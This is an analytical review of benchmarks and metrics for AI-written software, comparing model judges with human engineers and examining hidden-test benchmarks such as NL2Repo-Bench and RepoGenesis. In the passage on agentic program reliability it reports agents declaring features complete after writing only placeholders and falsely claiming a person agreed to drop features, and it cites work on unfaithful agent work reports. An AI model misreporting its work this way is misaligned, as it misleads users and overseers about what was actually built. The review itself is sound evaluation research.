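Codex's tests had slightly higher coverage than the human suites but killed slightly fewer mutants, so the two measures can rank suites differently. The number of tests is no more reliable, since the human suites had the most tests and came third. About one in seven of the human tests was vacuous, meaning that it still passed when an empty stand-in replaced the code it was supposed to check. The rate was much the same for Claude and Cursor, so the problem is not unique to language models.

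*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares Claude's tests with two collections of human-written tests using four methods, including two kinds of mutation testing, and finds them broadly comparable on each.

These results are compatible with the low scores that Egashira and colleagues report, because the Claude study evaluates individual tests, while theirs evaluates whole suites written from a specification. An agent can write tests that are individually as good as a person's and still leave out many of the requirements. Its suite would then have high validity but a low mutation score.

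Agents also write better tests when the task tells them what behaviour to check, as the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified do. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined tests that agents wrote while fixing issues from that benchmark. Of 1,962 mutants of the code the agents had changed, the agents' tests killed 68.1%, the benchmark's hidden tests killed 77.1%, and the tests already in the files the agents edited killed 45.6%.

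The hidden tests missed almost a quarter of the mutants, and the agents' tests caught some of these. Of all 1,962 mutants, 5.2% were caught only by the agents' tests, and not by the hidden or existing ones.

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) examines how tests are written, not what they detect. It counts an assertion, the line in a test that states what should be true, as weak if it checks only that something exists, that a condition holds or that a value has a certain type. In open-source projects, 14.3% of agents' assertions were weak, compared with 11.9% of people's. The difference is small, and in one sample the method could not classify about 12% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of the human ones.

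This measure would also miss the faulty test of link editing. The test checks that the status is exactly 200, which counts as a strong assertion because it specifies a value. But 200 is the wrong thing to check, and you can only see that if you know what the program should do.

Larger test suites had higher mutation scores in TestSuiteBench, but *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that models write fewer and more precise tests as they improve. The tasks differ. *SWE Atlas* asks for tests that fill particular gaps, and its grading penalises irrelevant ones, whereas a suite for a whole specification needs at least one test for every requirement. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a high test count is good without knowing which kind of task produced it.

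### Where these metrics are useful

Even a crude check helps during a build, because the agent can act on a failure. Holt and colleagues plot the number of errors during runs of the chat task. Code-L2MAC removed errors after its harness reported them, while AutoGPT had no such check and kept adding code on top of its errors.

Self-written tests also protect features that already work. If a test passed before a change and fails afterwards, the change has affected something, even if the test poorly describes what the user wanted.

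Once a harness uses a check as feedback, the final result on that check is weak evidence of the model's ability. An evaluator would learn more by recording how many errors the first version contained, how many the agent repaired, and how many rounds the repairs took. At least for errors the check can detect, these counts would give rough estimates of the step accuracy and repair rate that the theory of long builds depends on.

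Graders can also use the metrics to choose which programs to examine more closely. They can reject a program that Python cannot load before anyone tests it by hand, and they should open the files if an event planner has only 24 lines. A coverage report is more useful as a list of unexecuted lines than as a percentage. For the link shortener, that list would have included the two lines that redirect visitors.

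To measure how well an agent writes tests, evaluators need to run those tests on programs with known faults. This is difficult with Code-L2MAC's tests, because they load files and classes by name and would fail on any program organised differently. If the system-design prompt specified the format of a few web requests, which hidden tests would also require, an agent's tests could run on any link shortener that followed it. The evaluator could then prepare one correct version and several faulty ones, such as one that sends visitors to an error message when a link has expired, and count how many fail the agent's tests.

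## Feature counts by model judges and by human engineers

Of the metrics in the L2MAC benchmark, only Features % compares a program with what the user asked for. To calculate it, software joins all the generated files into one text, with each file's name above its contents. It sends this text to GPT-4 with the numbered feature checklist and instructions to count how many of the features the code implements and end the answer with a line such as "FEATURES_FUNCTIONAL=15". A script extracts the number from this line, and the score is that number divided by the number of features on the checklist.

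GPT-4 has to work out from the text alone how the program would behave in use, because nothing runs it. The parser reads only the final number, so if GPT-4 adds up its ticks wrongly, the wrong total goes into the results.

Holt and colleagues wanted a graded score because nearly all software contains bugs. Almost every program would fail a test of whether it fully works, and fixing one bug among several would not change the result. Counting the expected features that work gives credit for partial success. But GPT-4 must still give a yes or no for each feature, so the same problem remains on a smaller scale. For example, "Edit or delete" is a single item on the link-shortener checklist, and the prompt doesn't explain how to count a program that can only delete.

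### One evaluation in detail

The paper reproduces one evaluation in full, of a link shortener generated by Code-L2MAC. GPT-4 marked 15 of the 17 features as implemented, for a score of 88%. It correctly left the other two unmarked, since the program offers no custom links and records each visitor's IP address without looking up the location.

At least two of the 15 ticks are wrong. One is for letting users edit or delete their links, but the program has no function that edits a link. It has a function that removes a link from a user's list, but no web route calls it. The only "delete" action a user can request removes the entire account.

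The other feature scored as working is letting users set an expiry date. The function that creates short links takes an expiry time in minutes and defaults to 15. The web route never passes a value, so users cannot choose one, and every link they create stops working after 15 minutes. Anyone who used the service for an afternoon would notice this.

Without these two ticks the program has 13 of 17 features, or 76%. Two more ticks are debatable. The program lists the clicks on a link but doesn't give a total, and users have to look up the analytics for each link separately. A strict reader would count only 11 features, or 65%. Because the checklist is vague, two engineers could agree about what the code does and still give scores 12 points apart.

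In both clear errors, the code contains part of the feature under a suitable name (a "delete_url" function and an "expiration_minutes" setting). One of the program's own tests, which GPT-4 also read, confirms that a link can expire after a minute. To find the faults, GPT-4 would have had to start from the web routes and notice which connections were missing. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, warn of a similar problem with the summaries that agents write of their own work. An evaluator that credits stated success may be rewarding the summary instead of the program.

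### The comparison with human engineers

To check the metric, Holt and colleagues hired two professional software engineers from outside the team. The engineers reviewed programs from three runs of three systems on each of the main tasks, and counted only the features they had verified as correct and complete.

| Task | System | Engineers | GPT-4 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link shortener | GPT-4 alone | 31.4% | 53.6% | +22.2 |
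| Link shortener | AutoGPT | 15.7% | 25.3% | +9.6 |
| Link shortener | Code-L2MAC | 78.4% | 91.6% | +13.2 |
| Microblog | GPT-4 alone | 11.1% | 19.5% | +8.4 |
| Microblog | AutoGPT | 6.4% | 33.3% | +27.0 |
| Microblog | Code-L2MAC | 61.9% | 82.4% | +20.5 |
| Chat | GPT-4 alone | 10.0% | 11.0% | +1.0 |
| Chat | AutoGPT | 15.0% | 23.1% | +8.1 |
| Chat | Code-L2MAC | 60.0% | 59.4% | −0.6 |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.976 between the two sets of scores and concludes that Features % is a good proxy for human review. But the judge's scores are higher than the engineers' in eight of the nine comparisons, and average about 12 points higher across all nine. On the microblog, the judge also reversed the engineers' ranking of the two weaker systems, scoring AutoGPT well above GPT-4 alone.

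Both problems can occur even when the correlation is high. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. A judge that always gave 20 points too many would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

The reversal is hard to see in the correlation because Code-L2MAC is so far ahead of the other two systems. Any judge that scores Code-L2MAC far above them will get a high correlation, almost regardless of how it scores the other two. For the microblog alone, the correlation is 0.96 even though two of the three systems are in the wrong order.

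The published 0.976 matches the average of the correlations for the three tasks, each calculated from only three points. Across all nine pairs, the correlation is 0.945, but it falls to 0.76 without Code-L2MAC. The rank correlation for all nine pairs, which considers only their order, is 0.83.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The judge's scores are identical to the ten-run averages in the paper's main results, but the engineers reviewed three runs, so the two columns seem to describe partly different programs. That could account for some of the gap, especially for AutoGPT, whose results varied a lot. The reversal also depends on very few features, since the engineers' percentages for the microblog correspond to 7 of 63 features for GPT-4 alone and 4 of 63 for AutoGPT. Because the paper gives one figure for both engineers, readers cannot tell how often they disagreed.

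The engineers' counts support the paper's main conclusion. Averaged over the three tasks, Code-L2MAC beat GPT-4 alone by 49 points in the engineers' counts and by 50 in the judge's. The judge's scores are less reliable as a description of the programs themselves. The judge counted 22% of the requested features as missing or faulty in Code-L2MAC's programs, while the engineers counted 33%.

### Agreement on individual features

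A better check compares the two verdicts on each feature. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses a bias coefficient. Each verdict is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the coefficient is the judge's verdict minus the true one, averaged over all the features. In the printed link shortener, two wrong ticks among 17 features give a coefficient of about +0.12. Wrong ticks and wrong blanks cancel out, so an inaccurate judge can still have a coefficient of zero. An evaluator therefore also needs the share of verdicts that are right.

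*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) reports agreement between model and human judges for a method close to Features %. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three computer science graduate students each decided whether 10 generated projects met 546 requirements. The model agreed with individual students on 76% to 84% of the requirements, nearly as often as the students agreed with one another (78% to 88%). The model and a given student still disagreed on roughly 110 requirements. If most of those disagreements went in the same direction, the overall score could be wrong by well over ten points.

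Agreement also depends on how many requirements the programs meet. If a program meets only a fifth of them, a judge that marks every requirement as unmet will be right 80% of the time.

### Judges that search the project

A judge can also be a coding agent that looks for evidence, instead of a model that reads whatever the evaluator pastes into a prompt. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of judge in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, using DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements. Three harnesses, all using GPT-4o, attempted the tasks. Three people then graded the results independently and debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

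These are the results when the judges saw only the finished files:

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, human consensus | 22.1% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Requirements met, plain model judge | 19.4% | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| Requirements met, agent judge | 25.4% | 53.0% | 42.6% |
| Verdicts matching the consensus, plain model judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Verdicts matching the consensus, agent judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
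| Verdicts matching the consensus, average single person | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |

The plain judge ranked MetaGPT first, although people had ranked it a distant last. The plain judge also erred in the opposite direction from the L2MAC judge, missing about three-quarters of the requirements that GPT-Pilot and OpenHands had met. Its 60.4% agreement with people on OpenHands is barely better than the 57.1% it would have achieved by marking every requirement as unmet.

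The agent judge first maps the project's structure, then locates the files that a requirement refers to, reads them and gives a verdict. It can open images and documents as well as code, which matters because some DevAI tasks ask for saved output, such as pictures of a certain size. When Zhuge and colleagues added these abilities one at a time, agreement on OpenHands rose from 65% with none to 76% with the map, 82% with file reading and 90% with file location. The plain judge probably erred mainly because it lacked the right evidence.

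However, the agent judge never runs the program, and it scored GPT-Pilot eight points too high. The programs were also small, averaging 273 lines for GPT-Pilot and fewer for the others.

Each DevAI requirement lists the other requirements it depends on, and a stricter version of the score, unlike Features %, gives credit only if those are met too. This lowers the human consensus score from 44.8% to 29.0% for GPT-Pilot and from 22.1% to 6.6% for MetaGPT.

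### Judges that see the program run

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code from scratch. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to write a weighted list of criteria. The agent doesn't see these criteria, which total 8,316 across the 20 papers. When the agent finishes, software copies its work to a clean machine and runs it before a model judge grades the criteria one by one.

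The criteria cover whether the code looks correct, whether the right experiments ran, and whether their results match the paper. To measure the judge's accuracy, people graded attempts at five papers by hand. With o3-mini as the judge, the F1 scores were:

| What the judge had to decide | o3-mini | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code appear to implement this correctly? | 0.72 | 0.45 |
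| Did this experiment run? | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Do the results match the paper? | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The judge did worst when it could only read code, and the Features % judge only reads code. Starace and colleagues consider fully verifying code without running it infeasible in practice. Reading also gets harder as programs grow. When a project didn't fit in the judge's context window, the judge ranked the files by relevance and read at most ten for each criterion, so it could miss faults in the files it didn't read.

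A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code, without running it. Grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66, but for OpenAI's o1 model the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.48. In a harness that stopped it from finishing early, o1 met 43.3% of the criteria about code, 4.5% of those about running experiments and none of those about results. Lenient grading cannot explain all of this drop, because machine-learning experiments are hard to complete even with good code. The best human attempts on three of the papers scored 72.4%, 20.4% and 8.9% on the same three kinds of criteria.

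These judges date from early 2025. A current agent can run a program and write its own checks, which gives it better evidence, but it can still misread the specification. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents at building checks from a written specification. The checks had to catch a program that violated the specification and accept one that satisfied it. The agents missed the violation on 18% to 35% of the 291 tasks, rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%, and got both right on only 45% to 63%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of catching violations was eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but so was its rate of false alarms, so counting only the faults each agent found would have overrated it.

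### What else changes a verdict

The way code is presented also affects model judges. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) kept the code the same and changed one detail of the judge's prompt at a time, such as a hint about who had written the code. The verdicts often changed, in some settings enough to alter the ranking of the models. Repeated evaluations of the same code can also produce different verdicts.

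*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that model judges may favour code that resembles their own. In the L2MAC comparison, GPT-4 wrote and graded all the programs, so a general preference for its own style would have raised every system's score. In a comparison between different models, the same preference could change which one ranks first.

There is no standard correction for leniency, because judges are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* is mainly about overcorrection, in which a model finds fault with code that meets its requirements. In *DevBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 450 short pieces of code scores out of ten. Its score differed from the human average by more than two points in 50 cases, and was too high in 31 and too low in 19. Some of the code it scored too high had functions that nobody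 had requested. Subtracting 12 points from every Features % score would therefore be a mistake with a different judge or a different set of tasks.

Test results can help model judges if the results are trustworthy and the judges use them. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six model reviewers received official test results in place of unverified evidence. Five rejected fewer acceptable changes, and two then judged every change correctly. These gains are an upper limit, since official results nearly reveal the answer. The paper also describes an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

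The checklist itself seems to be a good idea. *RepoProbe* (2026), which grades written answers to questions about software projects, found that checking an answer against a list gave more stable results than asking a judge for one overall score.

### What expert reviewers find

Engineers who review code also look for things that no feature list includes. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project) that addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, and decided whether they would accept each one. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it.

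The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this baseline, so a 34% approval rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

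Some rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or failure to follow the project's conventions. Others were for changes that passed the hidden tests but broke something elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on the models' abilities. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a rejected change. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

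How far the result applies to whole codebases is uncertain. The original human changes averaged about 17 lines, and a program that starts from an empty folder has no existing conventions to break. But reviewers of a whole program have far more to assess, including the architecture. A service with every feature on its checklist would score 100% on Features %, even if its code were so tangled that the next feature would take a week to add.

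People who work with larger generated programs also find missing features that tests overlooked. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) reports that agents declared features complete after writing only a placeholder, and skipped others after wrongly claiming that a person had agreed to drop them. One program passed all of its agent-written tests but could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Finding and fixing what was missing took about another week. The study concludes that checking the programs had become a bigger obstacle than generating them.

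### The case for a model judge

Despite these faults, a judge can accept any architecture, which is a large advantage over tests written in advance. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that the tests in benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. METR found little of this in its own sample, where only 1 of 27 issues had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted. But those were changes to existing code, not whole programs like those in DesBench, where mismatched names were the main problem.

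Model judges also cost less than human graders. Grading all of DevAI took people 86.5 hours, which would cost about $1,300 even at $15 an hour. The agent judge took two hours and cost $31, about a dollar more than the plain model judge. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours to grade each attempt and would cost $1,200, compared with $66 for the o3-mini judge. If people did the grading, few researchers could afford ten runs of six systems on dozens of tasks.

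A single human reviewer is also an imperfect standard. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. On DevAI, pairs of evaluators disagreed on 10% to 30% of the requirements. One evaluator's verdicts on GPT-Pilot differed from the later consensus 24% of the time, while the majority vote of the three evaluators differed from it 6% of the time.

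Some simple changes could improve the judging. For each feature, the judge could name the web request a user would send, and the evaluator could send it to the running program and show the judge the response. In the printed link shortener, this would have exposed both features that the judge wrongly ticked, since no request edits a link or sets an expiry date. An agent that operates the finished service through a browser could also expose such errors, without reading the code. Software should compute the score from the judge's individual verdicts, which would also let other researchers see which features the judge accepted.

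People can then check a random sample of the verdicts for every system in the comparison. If a judge wrongly accepts 15% of features and wrongly rejects 3%, its scores are 12 points too high, and a sample of 200 features would measure that error to within about six points. The DevAI evaluators needed about five minutes per requirement, including the debates, and at that pace checking the sample would take about 16 hours per system. The estimate would be less precise if the errors were clustered in a few programs, so the sample should cover as many programs as possible.

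## Hidden tests for repositories written from a specification

A hidden test runs the program instead of having a judge read it, so the test must use the same names as the program. A test for a link shortener might send a long address to "/shorten" in a field called "url". A program that expects "/links" and "address" fails this test, even if it works correctly in a browser. This problem arises whenever a prompt lets the model choose the names.

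Evaluators can either rewrite the tests to fit each program or put the names in the specification before the model starts.

### Rewriting the tests for each program

Holt and colleagues tried the first approach as another check on Features %. People wrote tests for one task, and GPT-4 adapted them to the names used in each generated codebase. The test results had a correlation of 0.928 with Features % when the model had not seen the tests while building the codebase, and 0.695 when it had.

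Both figures come from five runs of a single task and have very wide margins of error, so the difference could easily be chance. A drop would still make sense, because a model that can see the tests may concentrate on passing them and neglect features they don't check.

The way GPT-4 ports a test can also affect the result. In the Code-L2MAC link shortener whose tests missed so many faults, the function that creates short links exists, but no web route calls it. A ported test of link creation could call the function directly and pass, even though no visitor can shorten an address. It could also look for a route and fail because there is none. GPT-4 also wrote the programs and counted the features, so a consistent misreading could affect both the test results and the feature counts and raise the correlation between them.

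### Putting the names in the specification

*NL2Repo-Bench* takes the second approach. Each of its 104 tasks is to recreate an existing Python library from a written description, and the library's own test suite grades the result. The team, led by researchers at ByteDance, chose libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines that were created or updated in the past three years and whose original code passed all its tests. Most are fairly small, with 72 of the 104 at roughly 4,000 lines or fewer. The largest categories are system tools (24 tasks) and data analysis (18).

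The tests import functions by name, so the description must include every name they use. Annotators run a program that scans the library's syntax tree, a map of the code's structure, and lists every class, function and constant with its signature and file. They then describe what each item does, takes as input and returns. A second scan checks that nothing is missing. The team also tried the descriptions on coding agents, and a senior engineer examined the failed tests to see whether the agent or the description was at fault.

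In the earlier link shortener example, the storage file returned an empty value for an unknown link, while the web file expected an error. If the shortener were written as a library, an NL2Repo-Bench document would state which of the two the storage function returns. An agent that still got it wrong would be failing to follow an instruction, not making a poor design choice.

Each library's score is the share of its tests that pass, and the benchmark averages these scores. One missing name can stop pytest, the program that runs the tests, from loading any of the tests in a file. The team made pytest continue with the tests it could load, so that a few such errors would not reduce a library's score to zero.

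Agents could have looked up the libraries they were supposed to write, because the originals are public and the team placed no limits on the agents' tools. In OpenHands, the harness used for most runs, those tools included a web browser and a command for fetching web pages. The low scores in the first round suggest that agents rarely copied successfully, but a stronger agent might do so more often.

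### The first scores and the latest ones

These are some of the test pass rates from December 2025, with libraries grouped by the size of the original code. The last column counts the libraries that passed every test:

| Model and harness | Over 4,000 lines | 1,500–4,000 lines | Up to 1,500 lines | All libraries | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 25.1% | 44.5% | 51.8% | 40.2% | 3 |
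| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 21.4% | 43.0% | 55.3% | 39.9% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cursor | 24.8% | 41.4% | 52.9% | 39.2% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 16.1% | 41.3% | 53.1% | 37.0% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Cursor | 16.8% | 40.9% | 44.9% | 34.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenHands | 12.9% | 29.1% | 43.1% | 27.6% | 1 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 9.6% | 20.7% | 38.4% | 21.7% | 1 |

The best average test pass rate was about 40%, but no model passed every test for more than 5 of the 104 libraries (under 5%). Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most libraries despite a lower average pass rate than Sonnet 4.5, although a difference of one or two libraries could be due to chance.

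Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score was almost the same in all three harnesses, and *NL2Repo-Bench* concludes that the model matters much more than the harness. On the ten web-development libraries, however, Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.9% in Claude Code, 44.0% in Cursor and 37.3% in OpenHands. Ten libraries are too few to tell whether Claude Code is better at this kind of work. The comparison also covers only mature general-purpose agents, whereas Code-L2MAC's large advantage was over GPT-4 writing everything in one response.

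The ICML 2026 version of *NL2Repo-Bench* still gives 40% as the best score and describes the problem as largely unsolved. Later models have made that conclusion outdated. The benchmark table in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 scores 54.2%, up from 39.4% for its preview version, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the larger model at 61.5%. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 75.3%, nearly double the best score from eleven months earlier.

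These are average test pass rates, so they don't show how many libraries work completely. They can also overstate how much of a library works. If a link shortener's test suite had 50 tests of address checking and two of redirection, a program that never redirected anyone could score 96%. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *NL2Repo-Pro*, but also note that a single verdict on the whole task misses partial success.

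The benchmark has 150 tasks in five programming languages, and the median original library has 74,000 lines. The agent gets a separate specification for each feature and has no network access, so it cannot download the original library. It also gets an overview that arranges the features in layers by dependency. The overview makes a very large specification easier to follow, but it also leaves the agent with less planning to do.

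### Stopping early and losing track

Two models in the December tests often failed because they stopped working on the task. *NL2Repo-Bench* distinguishes agents that declared the task finished within 100 turns from agents that never declared it finished, usually because they were waiting for a reply or ran out of time.

| Model | Average turns | Declared finished within 100 turns | Never declared finished |
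|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 180.7 | 0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 13.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 70.2 | 49.0% | 46.2% |

GPT-5 tended to set up part of the library and then ask whether to continue, but it got no reply. Its 21.7% score therefore doesn't measure how well it could program, though stopping to ask is still a failure for anyone who wants unattended work. A harness that automatically replied "yes, continue" might have raised the score considerably. Code-L2MAC did something similar in 2023 by returning GPT-4 to its plan after each step.

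The Qwen model more often reported success. The team suggests that it relied on its reasoning to judge the code correct, without running enough tests. That is plausible, but the measure of premature finishes is crude because it includes any run that finishes within 100 turns, even if the library is small.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose as the team raised its turn limit from 50 to 200, slightly more turns than it normally used. Raising the limit further made little difference. Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns but scored only 22.7%.

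How the agents used their turns may explain some of this. Stronger agents tended to edit a file, run tests and edit again. Weaker ones often made several edits without testing, so errors accumulated, or kept listing and opening files without changing anything. This fits the theory of long builds, in which an agent that regularly checks its work repairs a larger share of its errors.

The evidence about planning is weaker. Across nine models, the number of times a model used the harness's task list correlated with its score at 0.71, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. GPT-5 devoted a larger share of its actions to the task list than any other model and still did badly.

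The team also attributes Claude's lead partly to its context window of up to a million tokens, but Claude's models may simply have been better at the work. The team estimates that a typical session needs about 19,000 tokens for the document, 10,000 to 50,000 for the code and 90,000 for the conversation. That is at most 160,000, which would fit within the roughly 256,000-token limit of most other models. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a 128,000-token window, also outscored GPT-5 and Kimi K2.

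Many of the finished libraries failed because their files did not work together. Python could not find a module, or a folder lacked the `__init__.py` file that marks it as a package, so functions that were correct on their own could not be used. In other cases, the names or inputs in the code did not match those in the tests, despite the detailed specification.

### Letting the agent see the tests

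To find out how much agents lose by not knowing the tests, the *NL2Repo-Bench* team gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code along with the usual document:

| | Document only | Document and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test pass rate, all libraries | 40.2% | 59.4% |
| Up to 1,500 lines | 51.8% | 73.2% |
| 1,500–4,000 lines | 44.5% | 67.5% |
| Over 4,000 lines | 25.1% | 35.6% |
| Libraries passing every test | 3 | 18 |

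The team emphasises that the score stayed below 60% even with this help, and infers that missing information was not the main problem. But the agent can also run the tests to find and repair its mistakes, or write code that handles the tested inputs and little else. The 19-point gain combines these effects with any benefit from the added information, so it doesn't measure how much the documents left out.

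Large libraries gained less than half as much as smaller ones. The large libraries' tests presumably revealed just as many faults, but the agent could not fix them all. By late 2026, Claude Opus 5 was scoring well above 59.4%, so the limit the team observed was specific to Sonnet 4.5.

### Does NL2Repo-Bench test design?

*NL2Repo-Bench* describes its task as building a library from an empty folder, with "no project scaffolding" and no signatures. It contrasts this with the earlier Commit0, which supplies both.

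Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026) disagree, writing in *Repo0* that NL2Repo-Bench bypasses the design stage by "providing a golden repository architecture as part of the input". They have a reason to stress this, since their own system, Repo0, designs architectures. But the annotator instructions in the appendix of the NL2Repo-Bench paper support their claim. Each document must include a complete directory layout, apart from the tests, and describe every function with its inputs and return values. It must also show how other code should import the functions, following examples from the test files.

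The two descriptions can be partly reconciled. In NL2Repo-Bench, the agent does start with an empty folder, and it has to create every file and package the result as an installable library. Import errors were common, so this work is a real part of the test. In Commit0, the files already exist. But both benchmarks give much the same information about the architecture, and an agent that follows an NL2Repo-Bench document doesn't have to decide how to divide the program.

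Some of this structure is unavoidable, because a library's specification has to name the public functions that users call, just as a web service's specification has to describe its requests. But the team could have left out the layout of the internal files, except for the names and import paths that the tests use, without affecting the grading. A high score on NL2Repo-Bench is therefore good evidence that an agent can implement a large, detailed specification consistently, but weak evidence that it could have written the design.

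### Large libraries from a short description

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced RepoCraft in *RPG*. It gives agents much more freedom. Agents write replacements for six well-known Python projects, including pandas (for data tables), scikit-learn (for machine learning) and Django (for websites). The originals range from 2,793 to 218,924 lines. The agent gets only a high-level description of the project under an invented name, such as "TableKit" for pandas, and has to decide which features to include and how to organise them. The evaluation has 1,052 tasks.

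Luo and colleagues also built a harness, ZeroRepo, that plans before it writes code. The plan is a graph whose nodes are features, each linked to a file or function, and whose edges show the data passed between them. ZeroRepo then writes the functions in dependency order and tests each one before moving on. It covered 81.5% of the expected functionality and passed 69.7% of the tests, compared with 54.2% and 33.9% for Claude Code.

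We can't compare 69.7% with a score on NL2Repo-Bench. When a description gives no function names, someone or something has to find the corresponding code in TableKit before a test written for pandas can run on it, and a wrong match could make a correct function fail. ZeroRepo also chooses features with the help of a catalogue of 1.5 million software capabilities, so its coverage partly reflects the catalogue and not just the model's planning.

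As with the renamed projects in Zero2Repo, invented names offer little protection against contamination, since a request for a Python library for data tables still identifies pandas. With only six projects in total, a few projects that a model remembers well could also strongly affect the average.

RepoCraft is nevertheless useful for comparing ways of designing a program. Repo0 and ZeroRepo both plan an architecture, but Repo0 keeps revising its plan before it starts coding. It splits a component, a part of the program with its own responsibility, when the component's duties have little to do with one another. To measure this, Chen, Teng and colleagues calculate

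cohesion = related pairs of requirements / all possible pairs of requirements.

For example, one component of a link shortener might generate codes, store links, check passwords and reset passwords. These four requirements form six pairs. If the first two are related to each other and the last two are related to each other, but no other pair is related, the cohesion is 2/6, or 0.33. Splitting the component into one for links and one for accounts gives each a cohesion of 1. Repo0 can also merge two components that serve many of the same requirements, and it stops when no more splits or merges are needed.

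With GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, Repo0's pass rate was 7.6 to 29.7 percentage points higher than ZeroRepo's, depending on the project and model. When splitting and merging were left to the model, without the measurements, it divided the program into too many pieces and the code became less correct. This second result is better evidence that architecture affects whether a program works, because Repo0 and ZeroRepo also differ in how they write and repair code. An NL2Repo-Bench document largely removes this effect by giving every agent the same architecture.

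### Web services with specified requests

*RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which comes closest to combining a system-design prompt with reliable tests. It has 30 web services for evaluation, including a chat room, a blog, a file store and several user-account systems. Each service's description specifies its endpoints (the addresses where it accepts particular kinds of request) and the format of the data going in and out. The tests send requests to the running service and don't inspect its code, so the agent can choose the files, functions and much of the storage design.

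The benchmark measures how many services start, how many of the requested endpoints exist, and how well the services pass the tests. These are the Python results, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model:

| System | Services that start | Endpoints implemented | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 95.45% | 69.57% | 23.67% |
| Cursor | 68.18% | 73.91% | 22.15% |
| Antigravity | 13.64% | 60.00% | 19.17% |
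| Qwen-Agent | 17.00% | 60.50% | 12.65% |
| MS-Agent | 12.00% | 69.00% | 9.50% |
| MetaGPT | 13.00% | 73.04% | 2.85% |
| DeepCode | 16.50% | 36.00% | 1.95% |

(The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 100% for services that start, but the highest figure in the main results is Copilot's 95.45%.)

MetaGPT implemented as many endpoints as Cursor, but most of its services never started, and its pass@1 was only 2.85%. Nearly all of Copilot's services started, but most of their behaviour was wrong. Like Features %, an endpoint count gives credit for code that looks complete, so it can be high even when most of the services don't work.

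Training can improve some of these measures much more than others. Peng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on successful builds of 76 other services. The share of its Python services that started rose from 4.55% to 30.15%, but its pass@1 rose from zero to 4.38%. GPT-5 mini had almost the same pass@1, 4.46%, although only 4.55% of its services started.

Pass@1 probably means something different here than in HumanEval. There are eight Java services and each score averages five runs, so the share of builds that pass every test should be a multiple of 2.5%. The best Java score, 21.45%, is not a multiple of 2.5%, but it would make sense as an average share of tests passed. If so, the 23.67% for Python is comparable to NL2Repo-Bench's 40%, not to its full-pass rate of under 5%.

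Some of the start-up rates are harder to explain. MetaGPT's rate on Java is 54%, which is also not a multiple of 2.5%, even though each attempt either starts or doesn't. Antigravity's Python services passed 19.17% of the tests, although only 13.64% of the services started. Either some tests ran on services that had failed the start-up check, or one of the numbers is wrong. The large gaps between systems are more reliable than the exact percentages.

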